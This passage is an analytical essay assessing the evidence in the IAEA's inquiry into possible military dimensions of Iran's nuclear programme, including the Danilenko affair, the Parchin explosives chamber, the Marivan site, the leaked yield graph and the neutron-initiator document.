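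The Agency did not name him, but it published the dates he was in Iran, his specialism and the reason he gave for being there, which was to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions and are used for purposes such as polishing. Within days The Washington Post had named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant had tracked him down, according to Dawn. He told Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme, though the Agency had not alleged that he was or had.

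Danilenko gave a fuller account to RFE/RL. He said he contacted the Iranian embassy in 1995 because he needed work, after three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet nuclear weapons centre. The Iranians asked him to lecture on making diamonds with explosives, and he said he did nothing else for six years. He argued that Iran would never have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. He called the Agency's description of him "black PR" and did not want to discuss it further. He had agreed to talk to inspectors, and what happened to him may have made other experts warier of doing the same.

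*ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) reports, from internal Agency papers, that Danilenko signed his contract with Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who headed the Physics Research Centre. The Agency believed that the Centre had run Iran's secret nuclear work in the 1990s. Danilenko told the Agency that he had lectured and had built a cylinder for explosions, and that the cylinder was not meant for experiments on spherical systems. The Agency came to suspect that this work was connected to a chamber at the Parchin military site. Danilenko did not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes.

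Porter (2011) argued in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* that Danilenko had only ever worked on nanodiamonds. Mark Gorwitz searched the open literature and found that Danilenko had also helped to develop inward-converging explosions and the systems that measure them, both vital to Soviet weapons. The two fields overlap, since the blast that compresses a bomb's core can also turn graphite into diamond. Danilenko could therefore have taught diamond production in good faith to people who wanted the physics for weapons. His employer's identity makes this more likely, but no public record shows him working on an Iranian weapon.

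### The charge that Israel forged the document

Porter made his case against the five-page document itself in Inter Press Service's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, published in October 2014. He began with the timing, arguing that Israel wanted to discredit the American intelligence conclusion, announced in December 2007, that Iran had halted its weapons programme. In March 2008 a writer for Jane's International Defence Review reported seeing documents on Iranian multipoint work from a source connected to a Western intelligence service, and contrasted them with the American conclusion. The Agency put the five-page document on its list that May. David Albright told Porter that Heinonen, then the Agency's safeguards chief, had obtained a document early that year that strengthened his trust in the earlier files. Albright thought it had "probably" come from Israel.

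Danilenko had co-written a paper in 1992 on measuring explosive shock waves with optical fibres, and anyone could find it online. Porter argued that a forger could have copied its method to make an invented experiment look like the work of a real visitor to Iran. Iran had made the simpler objection that nothing in the document connected it to Iran. Robert Kelley, a nuclear weapons expert who had led Agency inspections in Iraq, told Porter, "We've been taken for a ride on this whole thing."

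The timing shows that Israel had a motive, but a government with a genuine document would also have wanted to release it then. The paper on optical fibres is just as ambiguous. Agency experts thought its method was remarkably similar to the one in the Member State's material, but we would expect that whether Danilenko had taught the method to Iranian engineers or a forger had read his paper. Porter also dated Danilenko's lectures in Iran to between 2000 and 2005, which contradicts Iran's own dates.

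Iran's admission that it had worked on multipoint initiation is the best evidence against the forgery theory. If an outsider had invented an Iranian multipoint project in 2008, it would be a remarkable coincidence that Iran had a real one. The theory remains possible only if the forger knew of genuine conventional work and added the hemisphere.

Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Abadeh is Marivan*, report that the Iranian files Israel took from Tehran in 2018 cover the 2003 hemisphere experiment and other hemispherical tests that the Agency had not known about. One document lists four tests at the same site between 20 February and 20 April 2003. By May 2025 the Agency had concluded that Iran carried out four tests there with full-scale hemispherical systems, according to an account by Albright's institute in The Times of Israel's *Think tank*. This makes it unlikely that the five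 pages were forged. But the files came from Israel, the government Porter had suspected in the first place, and Israel withheld many of the relevant images because they might help others build a weapon. Someone who distrusted the five pages in 2008 therefore has some reason to distrust the files as well, though that doubt does not extend to what Iran itself admitted.

### A place called Marivan

In the annex, the Agency placed the 2003 experiment "in the region of Marivan". Marivan is a county in western Iran with 151 inhabited villages and about 170,000 people, as Porter noted in LobeLog's *Why Hasn’t the IAEA Followed Up Iran’s Inspection Offer?*. In November 2014 Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, offered inspectors "one managed access" to the region, meaning a single visit under agreed restrictions. He told the Board that the alleged site "does not exist in the real world",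 according to the Financial Tribune.

The Agency declined, and its spokesman said only that a visit did not help address its specific concerns. Porter concluded that the Member State had never identified a site. Kelley called Marivan "the litmus test for the credibility of the IAEA's 2011 report", because the experiment was among the report's most detailed claims. He wanted the Agency to check the claim and, if the claim proved false, withdraw or revise the annex.

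Hibbs defended the refusal, though he saw the appeal of going. Blix confirmed to him that the Additional Protocol lets a country invite inspectors so that it can clear its name. But Iran's Protocol was not in force, and Iran was offering one visit with no promise of another. If inspectors found nothing after more than ten years, Iran would probably declare the case closed.

In its final assessment of December 2015, the Agency said it had "reassessed" that the experiment took place at a location called "Marivan", and not in the region of that name. It did not explain how it had made or discovered the mistake. Presumably somebody had mistaken the name of a test site for the name of the town. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian place the site about 24 kilometres north of Abadeh in central Iran, hundreds of kilometres from the town.

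Porter was therefore probably right that nobody could find a plausible site in the Marivan region, but he should not have treated this as a sign that there had been no experiment. If the Agency had accepted the invitation, its inspectors would have searched the wrong part of the country, and their failure to find a site could have discredited a claim that was wrong only about the location. If Iranian officials knew of a site called Marivan near Abadeh, they risked little by making the offer.

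Inspectors eventually took samples near Abadeh in 2020. Once more, Iran accepted that there had been explosions but disputed what they were for. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it described the site as a disused mine where it had set off controlled explosions to dispose of old or faulty munitions, and it called the photographs of weapons-related tests there inauthentic.

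### What the Agency could establish about purpose

The Agency's conclusions in 2015 were cautious. It found that Iran's EBW detonators "have characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but acknowledged "a growing use" of such detonators for civilian and conventional military purposes, whereas in 2011 it had stressed how few these uses were. It described the multipoint technology similarly, as relevant to a nuclear device and "to a small number of alternative applications".

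Both findings concern what the technology could do, and Iran could accept them without admitting to a weapons project. The Agency did not state in either finding why Iran had done the work, or whether the 2003 hemispherical experiment had taken place.

Iran's admissions made it more likely that the intelligence described real work, but they did less to establish its purpose, because a country that wanted safer detonators and better conventional munitions would truthfully have admitted the same things. To tell that purpose from nuclear weapons development, inspectors needed facts that would differ between the two, such as when the work began, who had asked for it, what performance they required and what shape the engineers tested.

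The Agency came closest to this with the detonators, because Iran had named particular accidents and a particular industry. Inspectors could compare both with the dates of the work and found gaps. Iran was vaguer about multipoint initiation. The Agency reported that it saw hardware and was told of a need going back to the mid-1990s, but it reported no order, budget or specification from that time. Iran named no use for the cylindrical version that inspectors could check.

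## The explosives chamber at Parchin: a claim that inspectors could visit

The Agency could name only a region for the Marivan experiment, but it traced other suspected explosive tests to a particular building at Parchin, a military explosives complex near Tehran. The complex covers about 40 square kilometres and has hundreds of buildings, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, Kelley's January 2013 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

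Inspectors had already visited Parchin, after a Member State told the Agency in the early 2000s that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly together with nuclear material. In January 2005, Iran let them into only five buildings in one of the four areas that interested them, according to UN News' *Iran denies UN nuclear watchdog a second visit to military complex* (2005). It refused a second visit at first, then allowed one later that year. The inspectors saw nothing unusual in the buildings they entered, and their swabs showed no nuclear material, according to NTI's *Parchin Military Complex (Nuclear)*.

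The IAEA explained in the annex that those visits had found nothing because its staff had picked their areas of interest from the satellite images then available, and none of those areas included the building they later suspected. The visits therefore provided no evidence either way about that building, although Iran maintained that the IAEA had already inspected Parchin adequately.

### The cylinder and the book

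By 2011 Member States had told the Agency that Iran had built a large steel vessel at Parchin for hydrodynamic experiments. In these tests the blast makes a dense metal core flow like a liquid, and high-speed X-ray images can show whether the blast squeezes the core evenly. According to the Member States, Iran installed the vessel in 2000 and put up a building around it. Iran later raised an earth bank between this building and its neighbour. The Agency took the bank as a sign that Iran had probably used explosives inside.

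The Agency obtained commercial satellite images, which it called "consistent with this information". It also cited "independent evidence", including a publication by the foreign expert Danilenko. It said it had used this evidence to confirm when the cylinder was built, its dimensions, and that the cylinder as designed could contain an explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives.

*Modifications at the Parchin Site* (Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and Coughlin, 2015) reports that Danilenko's 2003 book describes a chamber he designed in 1999 and 2000. The chamber was 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across, with a 700-tonne block of reinforced concrete around its middle. These figures closely match what governments reported about Parchin. But Danilenko did not write that anyone had built the chamber, or mention Iran in connection with it.

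The agreement has two possible explanations. Danilenko may have designed the Parchin vessel and later described it in print, or somebody may have taken the figures from his book and attached them to a building in Iran. A European intelligence agency favoured the first explanation and said he had based the book on lectures he gave in Iran. The book can confirm the features of a design but not that a vessel exists at Parchin, and the Agency did not publish the rest of its independent evidence.

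Kelley (2015), in *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme*, argued for the second explanation. He examined a drawing of the chamber published by the Associated Press and supposedly based on an eyewitness's description. It showed four long fins running the length of the vessel, whereas real reinforcement would have encircled it. Kelley traced the fins to a blurred photograph in Danilenko's book of a smaller chamber resting on timbers, one of which looks like a fin. He concluded that an artist had copied the photograph. He also suspected that someone had coached the eyewitness, who gave dimensions that matched those in the book almost to the centimetre.

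Heinonen, the Agency's former safeguards chief, told the Associated Press that the drawing was "very similar" to a photograph he had seen and believed to be of the Parchin chamber. By his account, the Agency had obtained a photograph of the vessel in place. The Agency did not publish one, so outsiders had only the drawing to judge until *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) discussed pictures of a chamber that were said to come from Iran's own archive.

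### Whether Iran would have built one

Kelley also doubted that a bomb programme would need such a vessel, and called it "a white elephant", if it existed. He wrote that countries have usually done this kind of testing outdoors, and that Pakistan used tunnels in the 1980s. He thought the alleged chamber was too large for testing a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, and too small for a full-scale explosion. The hemispherical explosive tests described in the annex would not use uranium, so there would be none to contain.

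In *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, Albright and Avagyan (2013) replied that the Soviet, American and British weapons programmes had all used chambers. A chamber would hide tests from satellites and keep telltale material from spreading. They listed three kinds of test that might have fitted inside the Parchin chamber: a trial of the system for setting off the explosives, a scaled-down implosion around a uranium hemisphere, and a trial of an initiator containing a few grams of uranium. The first two would each have needed roughly 50 kilograms of explosives or less. They also quoted a senior American official who said, "We know explosive compression was done at this chamber," but gave no evidence in public.

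Kelley showed that Iran could have managed without a chamber, but Iran may still have built one. A government that expected foreign satellites overhead might accept the extra cost and inconvenience. The site was an odd choice if Iran wanted secrecy, though, because the building stood beside a divided highway and had little security, while the hills elsewhere at Parchin offered better cover.

The schedule is harder to explain. The chamber was allegedly installed in 2000, but Danilenko dated its design to 1999 and 2000. Kelley estimated that the steel alone would have weighed about 200 tonnes, with walls 70 to 100 millimetres thick. That is comparable to a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel, which few countries can make. He doubted that the Iranian factory alleged to have built the chamber could make it at all, let alone that quickly. Work might have started earlier than Danilenko's book suggests,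 because he had been in Iran since about 1996, but the Agency never published a timetable that answered Kelley's objection.

The berm was ambiguous too. In another part of the same series, Kelley compared it with dozens of others at Parchin. Blast berms there usually slope on both sides, stand some distance from the building and protect people in every direction. This one had a flat concrete face, stood right at the southern end and shielded little more than one small neighbouring building. He thought it was more likely to be a beam stop for an industrial X-ray machine, which manufacturers use to inspect welds. That is plausible, but it does not remove suspicion from the building, because the annex lists flash X-ray among the equipment for monitoring implosion tests.

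### The request and the building works

The Agency's negotiators asked for access to Parchin at both rounds of talks in Tehran, in January and February 2012, but Iran did not grant it. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, insisted that this was not a refusal and that a visit could follow once the two sides had agreed on terms, according to ISNA's *Soltanieh* (2012). Iran wanted to take the issues in a fixed order and close each one after the agreed steps, while the Agency wanted to be able to reopen an issue if new evidence emerged.

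Iran also had a legal argument. A writer for PBS (2012) pointed out that its safeguards agreement did not entitle inspectors to an ordinary visit to an undeclared military site, though resolution 1929 had since obliged Iran to admit them. The Agency could instead have demanded a special inspection, which would have let it set the procedures. Albright and Avagyan thought it probably should have done so early in 2012. A year later they expected Iran to defy such a demand, and feared that the dispute would then narrow to one building. Kelley wanted the Security Council to negotiate a visit by a separate team with more weapons expertise. Albright and Avagyan objected that he had not explained how to form such a team, and that it would undermine the Agency.

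Meanwhile Iran began to alter the site. In May 2012 the Agency reported extensive work at a place where "virtually no activity had been observed for a number of years". According to its later assessment, satellite images appeared to show Iran shrouding the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of its roof, while large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area. By August 2013 it had asphalted large parts of the site, and Albright and colleagues saw signs of more resurfacing in January 2015.

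Analysts disagreed even about what they saw. The Agency counted five other buildings or structures demolished. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security reported two, one of which Iran rebuilt. Kelley saw only one small outbuilding gone, probably a garage. He interpreted the covering on the main building as pink insulation, whereas the institute's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* describes a tent-like material, probably on scaffolding.

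They also disagreed about why Iran was doing the work. Kelley observed that bulldozers had worked across some 25 hectares but had left the ground just west of the building almost untouched. He thought this was ordinary construction, because someone trying to remove contamination would have cleaned all around the building. In 2015 he also suggested that Iran had been testing how good the Agency's intelligence was. Iran attributed activity that summer to road works near the Mamloo Dam, but Albright's institute used satellite images to dispute this, according to Ynet.

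Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, dismissed the idea of a clean-up, telling reporters that nobody could remove the evidence of a nuclear-linked test (Iran Watch, *Minister of Foreign Affairs Ali Akbar Salehi Comments*, 2012). Kelley made a similar point with an example from Syria. In 2008 the Agency found many particles of processed uranium at the site of a suspected reactor, even though Israel had bombed it and Syria had bulldozed it.

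Albright and Avagyan had a counterexample from Iran. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran while it rebuilt a building where it had secretly enriched uranium. Inspectors later found no enriched particles in swabs from that building, but they found some in a second building, where Iran had overlooked the ventilation system above a test stand. At both sites, traces could survive in places that nobody had cleaned thoroughly, so it was important that inspectors at Parchin be able to choose where to look.

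### Who took the samples

Under the Road-map of July 2015, Iran and the Agency agreed on a separate arrangement for sampling and a visual inspection at Parchin. Iranian staff collected the samples by wiping surfaces. Amano and Tero Varjoranta, then the Agency's head of safeguards, visited the building afterwards, on 20 September.

Daily Sabah (2015) noted that the Agency's own experts usually take such samples. Republicans in the US Congress cited the exception at Parchin as a flaw in the nuclear deal, according to The Washington Times (2015). A suspected country that takes its own samples might wipe the wrong spot, wipe too lightly or substitute a clean cloth.

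In *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta* (2015), Varjoranta answered that the process had 12 elements and that Iranians had taken part in only one. He said the sampling spots, kits, seals, cameras and location trackers all had to meet the Agency's requirements. The Agency trained everyone involved and kept the wiping under continuous surveillance. If anyone broke the chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample from start to finish, the process had to begin again. He added that the Agency had cooperated in this way with more than 40 countries. In *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano vouched for the samples' authenticity and said his staff had monitored the process.

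Iran gave a different account. Najafi, by then its ambassador to the Agency, told an Iranian news agency that no inspector had been allowed in "to take samples or supervise our sampling", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran*. Both accounts can be true if the Agency supervised remotely. Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, reported that it used video, still cameras and satellite positioning. *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, likewise described inspectors directing the work without being present.

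Cameras and seals guard well against Iran swapping the samples, but they are a weaker substitute for an inspector who can notice something odd and take a swipe sample from it. Amano and Varjoranta saw a ventilation system that appeared incomplete, the kind of place that had exposed Iran's work at Kalaye Electric, but they saw it after the Iranians had finished sampling. The Agency did not say whether the samples included it. Its access also covered only one building, according to Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, although inspectors had been interested in a second large building at the site.

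### The results

Amano and Varjoranta found no chamber or associated equipment. In its final assessment, the IAEA reported signs of recent refurbishment and "a floor with an unusual cross-section", which it did not explain.

Iran had told the Agency that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found none of the explosive compounds or ingredients they would have expected from long-term storage, but they found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The Agency judged two particles too few to indicate that nuclear material had been used there.

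In October Iran challenged the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph of its own. The Agency then acquired new images from several sources, at least one of them commercial. It wrote that these images supported earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. It concluded that its information did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's work there since February 2012 had "seriously undermined the Agency's ability to conduct effective verification".

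In its 2011 annex, the Agency had called the object an explosives vessel. In 2015 it described the object more cautiously, as a large cylinder that matched the chamber in Danilenko's publications. The Agency still described 70 kilograms of explosives as suitable for hydrodynamic tests, so Porter went too far when he argued in Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* that it had in effect dropped the link to such tests.

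Porter also noted that the Agency had named tungsten as a stand-in for uranium in the annex but now wrote only of "high density materials". Kelley had argued that October that tungsten was very hard to shape for these tests and too unlike uranium to give clear results. If Kelley was right, any serious test would have used uranium metal. Porter took the finding of only two uranium particles as proof that there had been no tests.

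American officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same two particles, telling The Wall Street Journal that the uranium was probably left over from past weapons work, according to a memo from FDD (2016), a Washington think tank. Neither side allowed enough for Iran's changes to the building. Had the room been left untouched, finding only two particles would have been good evidence against repeated uranium tests, because burning uranium leaves a fine, persistent dust. But Iran had replaced parts of the roof and walls, and a similar renovation at Kalaye Electric had left no enriched particles to find. Still, two particles are too few to rule out that the uranium came from somewhere else.

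The missing chemicals raise the same difficulty. Porter objected that sealed drums need not leave residue, and that the Agency's sampling was designed for nuclear particles. The renovation could also have removed traces of stored chemicals. If the Agency used the renovation to explain why it found little uranium, it could not consistently put much weight on finding no chemicals. The new images were better evidence against Iran's account, if they showed a 19-metre cylinder there before the building went up. Porter thought the description of the images suggested that they were unclear, and the Agency did not publish them.

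### Whether Iran could have removed it

In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2015) thought the empty building showed that there had never been a chamber. To remove one, he pointed out, Iran would have had to break up 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete before it could cut the steel into pieces and truck them away. He argued that satellite images would have shown the workers and lorries, and that Amano would have seen traces of the foundation.

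He wrote this ten days after the visit, before the Agency reported the unusual floor, which may or may not have been such a trace. Albright and colleagues had also seen many vehicles at the site, including large open trucks, between June and December 2012, when the building was under cover. This doesn't show that the trucks carried away a chamber, but it weakens Kelley's claim that such a removal would have been obvious. The building had reportedly been out of use since late 2003, so Iran could also have begun any removal years earlier.

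The later inspectors see an empty building, the less it counts against the claim. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that if the chamber existed, there was a one-in-ten chance that Iran had removed it by early 2012. Finding the building empty and unaltered at that point would have cut the odds that the claim was true to a tenth of their earlier value. If the chance of removal had risen to nine in ten by September 2015, the same finding would have cut the odds only to nine-tenths.

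Iran rebuilt the site before admitting inspectors, which is some evidence of concealment. If there had been no chamber, an early visit would have embarrassed the Agency and the governments behind the claim. But Iran might also have been guarding conventional military secrets or avoiding a precedent for visits to other bases, so the construction work could not show what had been in the building.

The Agency could still have looked for evidence elsewhere. A factory that made a 200-tonne vessel would have needed steel plate, heavy cranes, welders and a way to transport the vessel, and would probably have kept records. In February 2015, Albright and colleagues had named the alleged manufacturer, Azar AB Industries, and recommended that the Agency seek records and interviews. The Agency did not mention any visit to the factory in its final assessment. It asked Iran to clarify its research on monitored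 explosions but received no answer that did so.

Ten years later, satellite images raised a similar question about the neighbouring building, Taleghan 2. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security saw a cylindrical object about 36 metres long and 12 metres across inside a new domed structure there. The institute suspected the object was an explosives vessel but acknowledged that it could not tell from the images alone, according to Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025). By January 2026 Iran was covering the structure with concrete and earth, the institute reported (2026).

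## Computer modelling and the neutron source: claims of work after 2003

The suspected chamber at Parchin had reportedly been out of use since late 2003. Governments weighing sanctions or an attack cared more about what Iran had done since then. In its November 2011 report, the IAEA wrote that some activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device had continued after 2003 and that "some may still be ongoing". The most serious evidence of this later work concerned computer modelling and the neutron initiator, the component that starts a bomb's chain reaction. This evidence was fairly new, as ElBaradei had told the Board in 2008 that the Agency had no information on Iranian work on initiators or on the related physics.

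### The American estimate of 2007

US intelligence agencies had published their own joint judgement on 3 December 2007, in the summary of a National Intelligence Estimate. They had "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open, according to the text in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* reported that they had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.

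Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, wrote that the estimate had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Evidence of later weapons work could restore those grounds, so some governments had reason to look for it and others to doubt it. The Associated Press (2012) reported that Britain, France, Germany and Israel questioned the 2003 date.

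In the annex, the Agency accepted that Iran had stopped the AMAD Plan in late 2003. Member States told the Agency that Iran did so because its officials were worried about the security situation in Iraq and its neighbours, while the US agencies credited international pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. Member States also reported that some of the work had later resumed under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the AMAD Plan. His new organisation reportedly had at least seven research centres, which worked openly on conventional military projects, some with possible nuclear uses, and drew on university laboratories and students.

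Slavin thought the annex was consistent with the American estimate, and it mostly was. A government can close down a weapons programme while some of its scientists continue related calculations. The modelling allegedly took place in 2008 and 2009, after the period the estimate covered. The claim about the neutron source is harder to reconcile with the estimate, because it described a four-year programme that began around 2006.

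There was little evidence for the words "may still be ongoing". The latest modelling in the annex dated from 2009, and a four-year programme begun around 2006 would have ended around 2010. For 2011, the Agency had only one state's report that Fakhrizadeh had moved his offices and now led another new organisation. This suggested that his team still existed, but did not show what it was working on.

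### What two governments said about modelling

Two unnamed Member States told the Agency that Iran had simulated a sphere made up of the core components of a highly enriched uranium bomb. The studies calculated how neutrons would behave as a shock wave compressed the sphere, and then the yield, the energy the explosion would release. Agency staff, who had seen the models and results, wrote that it was "unclear" to them how such studies could apply to anything but a nuclear explosive. They had accepted that the detonators had other uses. If the modelling was real, its purpose was much less open to dispute than that of the detonators.

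Other governments had reported preparations for work of this kind. One told the Agency in 2005 that Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state in 1997 for courses on neutron calculations and on how shock waves act on metals. Iran replied in 2008 that nothing supported the claim. Another report described plans made in 2005 for a centre for hydrodynamic calculations and a databank of equations of state, which describe how a material responds to pressure and heat. A different state reported that a senior official in Fakhrizadeh's organisation had asked Shahid Beheshti University that year for help with calculations on a uranium sphere compressed by explosives.

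The Agency had found openly published Iranian papers on neutrons, particularly from groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities. It had also found papers on conventional subjects, such as the shaped charges in armour-piercing weapons.

### The leaked graph

A year later, on 27 November 2012, the Associated Press published a graph it had received from officials of "a country critical of Iran's atomic program". A senior diplomat, whom the AP described as neutral, confirmed that it was one of the diagrams used for the annex. The graph plotted power and energy against time in microseconds, and the AP read it as showing an explosion of about 50 kilotons, more than three times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Farsi caption described changes in output and energy "through power pulse" and did not mention a weapon. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said he had not heard of the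 project.

Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, soon found that the two curves did not agree. Power is the rate of energy release, so the area under the power curve should equal the total energy. But the power axis was labelled in kilotons per second, and on that scale the total came to nearly 2 million kilotons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded 57,000 kilotons, according to the Associated Press article *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*.

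Albright pointed out that the total fell to about 50 kilotons if the axis was really in joules per 10 nanoseconds. The arithmetic supports him. A kiloton is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so:

1 kiloton per second = 4.184 × 10¹² joules per second

1 joule per 10 nanoseconds = 10⁸ joules per second

The first unit is about 42,000 times the second, and 2 million kilotons divided by 42,000 is about 48. Ten nanoseconds is also a natural choice, because physicists use that interval, called a "shake", for fast nuclear processes. Whoever made the graph therefore probably used consistent numbers but mislabelled the axis. Either an Iranian scientist or a forger could have made that mistake.

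The senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the Iranian nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari had deliberately changed the units on the label so that officials could follow his presentation. The Agency also had a spreadsheet, thought to be Shahriari's, with the data for a yield of 50 kilotons. Nobody could ask Shahriari, because assassins had killed him in 2010. Porter objected in IPS's *Iranian Bomb Graph Appears Adapted from One on Internet* (2012) that nobody had explained why a correct graph would have been harder to understand. The objection is a good one. Shahriari could have converted the figures to kilotons correctly with one multiplication, so a careless slip is easier to believe than a deliberate change. Butt and Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the spreadsheet proved little if it held only the points plotted on the graph.

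Porter also found a possible source for the graph. In January 2009 Walter Seifritz, a retired Swiss nuclear engineer, had published a similar curve in the journal Nuclear Engineering and Design, for an explosion of roughly 18 kilotons. Kemp suspected that whoever made the graph had found the paper in the open literature and made their own version. Butt thought a forger might have done the same, since a planted document would be more convincing if it resembled the simple models anyone can find online. An Iranian copy made in 2009 and a later forgery would both fit the period the two governments gave, so the paper's date does not help to choose between these explanations.

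Other sceptics doubted that the graph concerned a bomb. According to Common Dreams' *Fake AP Graph Exposes Israeli Fraud and IAEA Credulity* (2012), Kelley, the former inspector, wrote in an email to LobeLog that it looked like a student exercise in integration, partly because the curve was too symmetrical for a nuclear explosion. Porter's comparison with Seifritz relied on the curve being lopsided, so the critics disagreed even about its shape. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, believed that Iran had run a secret weapons programme until 2003 and expected such calculations to exist, but he was not convinced that this was one of them. In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012), he wondered whether "kT" might stand for Boltzmann's constant times temperature, a unit of energy for molecules, though he thought this unlikely.

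Albright argued that the curve resembled one from a Los Alamos computer code, published in 1972. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress disagreed in *A Graphic Distraction*, published by WMD Junction. They replied that the Los Alamos curve peaked within three or four shakes, while the leaked one peaked only after about thirteen, too slow for a fission explosion of any size. More importantly, they added that no analysis of the physics could show where the graph came from. Their comparison makes it unlikely that the graph came from an advanced weapons code. It could still be genuine but crude work, which would be evidence of Iranian interest in the subject if an Iranian official had really commissioned it.

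The senior diplomat said that Agency investigators had noticed the error soon after receiving the graph in 2011. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, concluded from his conversations that the staff had probably debated whether the graph was genuine and what it implied. In the annex, the Agency mentioned only that it had seen results. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress wanted the Agency to leave out any evidence whose authenticity was in the slightest doubt, which would have excluded most of what governments had supplied. The Agency could instead have told the Board that one of the diagrams contained a large error and that it still thought the material significant.

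The leak hurt the investigation it was meant to help. A European diplomat told The Guardian that the leak's main effect would be to compromise the Agency's inquiry, according to Salon's *Israel suspected of leaks to incriminate Iran* (2012). When asked about the graph in Washington, Amano said he could not discuss it, so he could not defend or disown the evidence. Soltanieh told the Board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to pry into developing countries' national security.

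### The 2015 finding on modelling

Iran discussed the modelling with the Agency in October 2014. It said that the published neutron calculations came from the work of one named person with a doctorate, and it showed the Agency that person's thesis in April 2015. It denied that anyone in Iran had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device. Iran said the modelling of high explosives was for conventional weapons and refused to discuss it further.

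The IAEA compared the Iranian papers with the studies that Member States had described. In its final assessment, it noted "some similarity", including matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters. Such matches would be expected if the same researchers had written both, but someone inventing a secret Iranian study could also have copied passages from Iranian journals, much as Porter suspected a forger of copying Danilenko's paper on optical fibres. The IAEA did not publish the passages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the matches included errors or unpublished details that would favour one explanation.

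Even so, the IAEA reached one of its firmest conclusions in this area. It assessed that Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, whereas it had said only that the detonator technology had characteristics relevant to such a device. However, it called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented" and noted that some hydrodynamic modelling also applies to conventional explosives.

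The finding covers more years than the 2008 and 2009 studies that had worried the Agency most in the annex. Member States had sent more information since 2011, which the Agency found consistent with what it already had. One of them had reported a project from 2009 on equations of state for "materials of concern". The Agency did not mention the graph or explain what had persuaded it. Its description of the calculations would fit a few researchers working on parts of the problem much better than a full design effort.

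### The two-page document on a neutron source

The Times of London had published a document about the neutron initiator on 14 December 2009, almost two years before the annex. The two-page Persian document was titled "Outlook for special neutron-related activities over the next 4 years". It had no date, but foreign intelligence services placed it in 2007, according to UPI (2009). If they were right, the American judgement that Iran had not restarted its weapons work was probably wrong.

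An implosion bomb needs a burst of neutrons at the moment the explosives have squeezed its core. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Questions and Answers regarding Iranian document* (2010) interpreted the Iranian document as a plan to test a source that would produce such a burst when explosives compressed it. The source would contain uranium combined with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An analysis in The Guardian suggested that the document was about developing and selling plasma focus devices, laboratory machines that produce neutrons. The institute answered that the document discussed selling them only as a digression. The machines were meant to calibrate detectors for a separate "hot source", and the plan included mobile laboratories, which would make sense for a test with explosives. The institute had the better reading, though it acknowledged that the document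 did not mention nuclear weapons.

It was harder to judge whether the document was genuine. Intelligence officials said they had not authenticated it, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tidy memo in Persian is scrutinized by spy agencies* (2009), and one US official said the information had been "sloshing around for well over a year". Philip Giraldi, a former CIA officer, told Inter Press Service that US intelligence considered the document a forgery, but no American agency confirmed this publicly. Critics noticed that the document had no security markings and named neither a sender nor a recipient.

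In an essay that SIPRI republished, Kelley added that ElBaradei had rejected the document when the Agency received it in 2009. Kelley wrote that it had no clear source and no record of who had held it, that mistakes in the Farsi suggested a foreign author, and that it appeared to have been typed with Arabic software. Kelley also recalled that The Times' sister paper, the Sunday Times, had given the Agency documents in 1995 about a revived Iraqi weapons programme, and that the Agency had found them to be forgeries.

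The institute attributed some of these flaws to the source, who it said had removed the headings and retyped the text to protect intelligence methods. The source had told The Times this, but the newspaper presented the result as a photocopy of a complete document. Retyping could account for the missing markings and the Arabic software, and perhaps for some of the mistakes in the Farsi. But it explains only the newspaper's version, because according to the institute the source had given governments and the Agency the document "in a different form". If Kelley was describing the Agency's copy, that copy also had serious problems.

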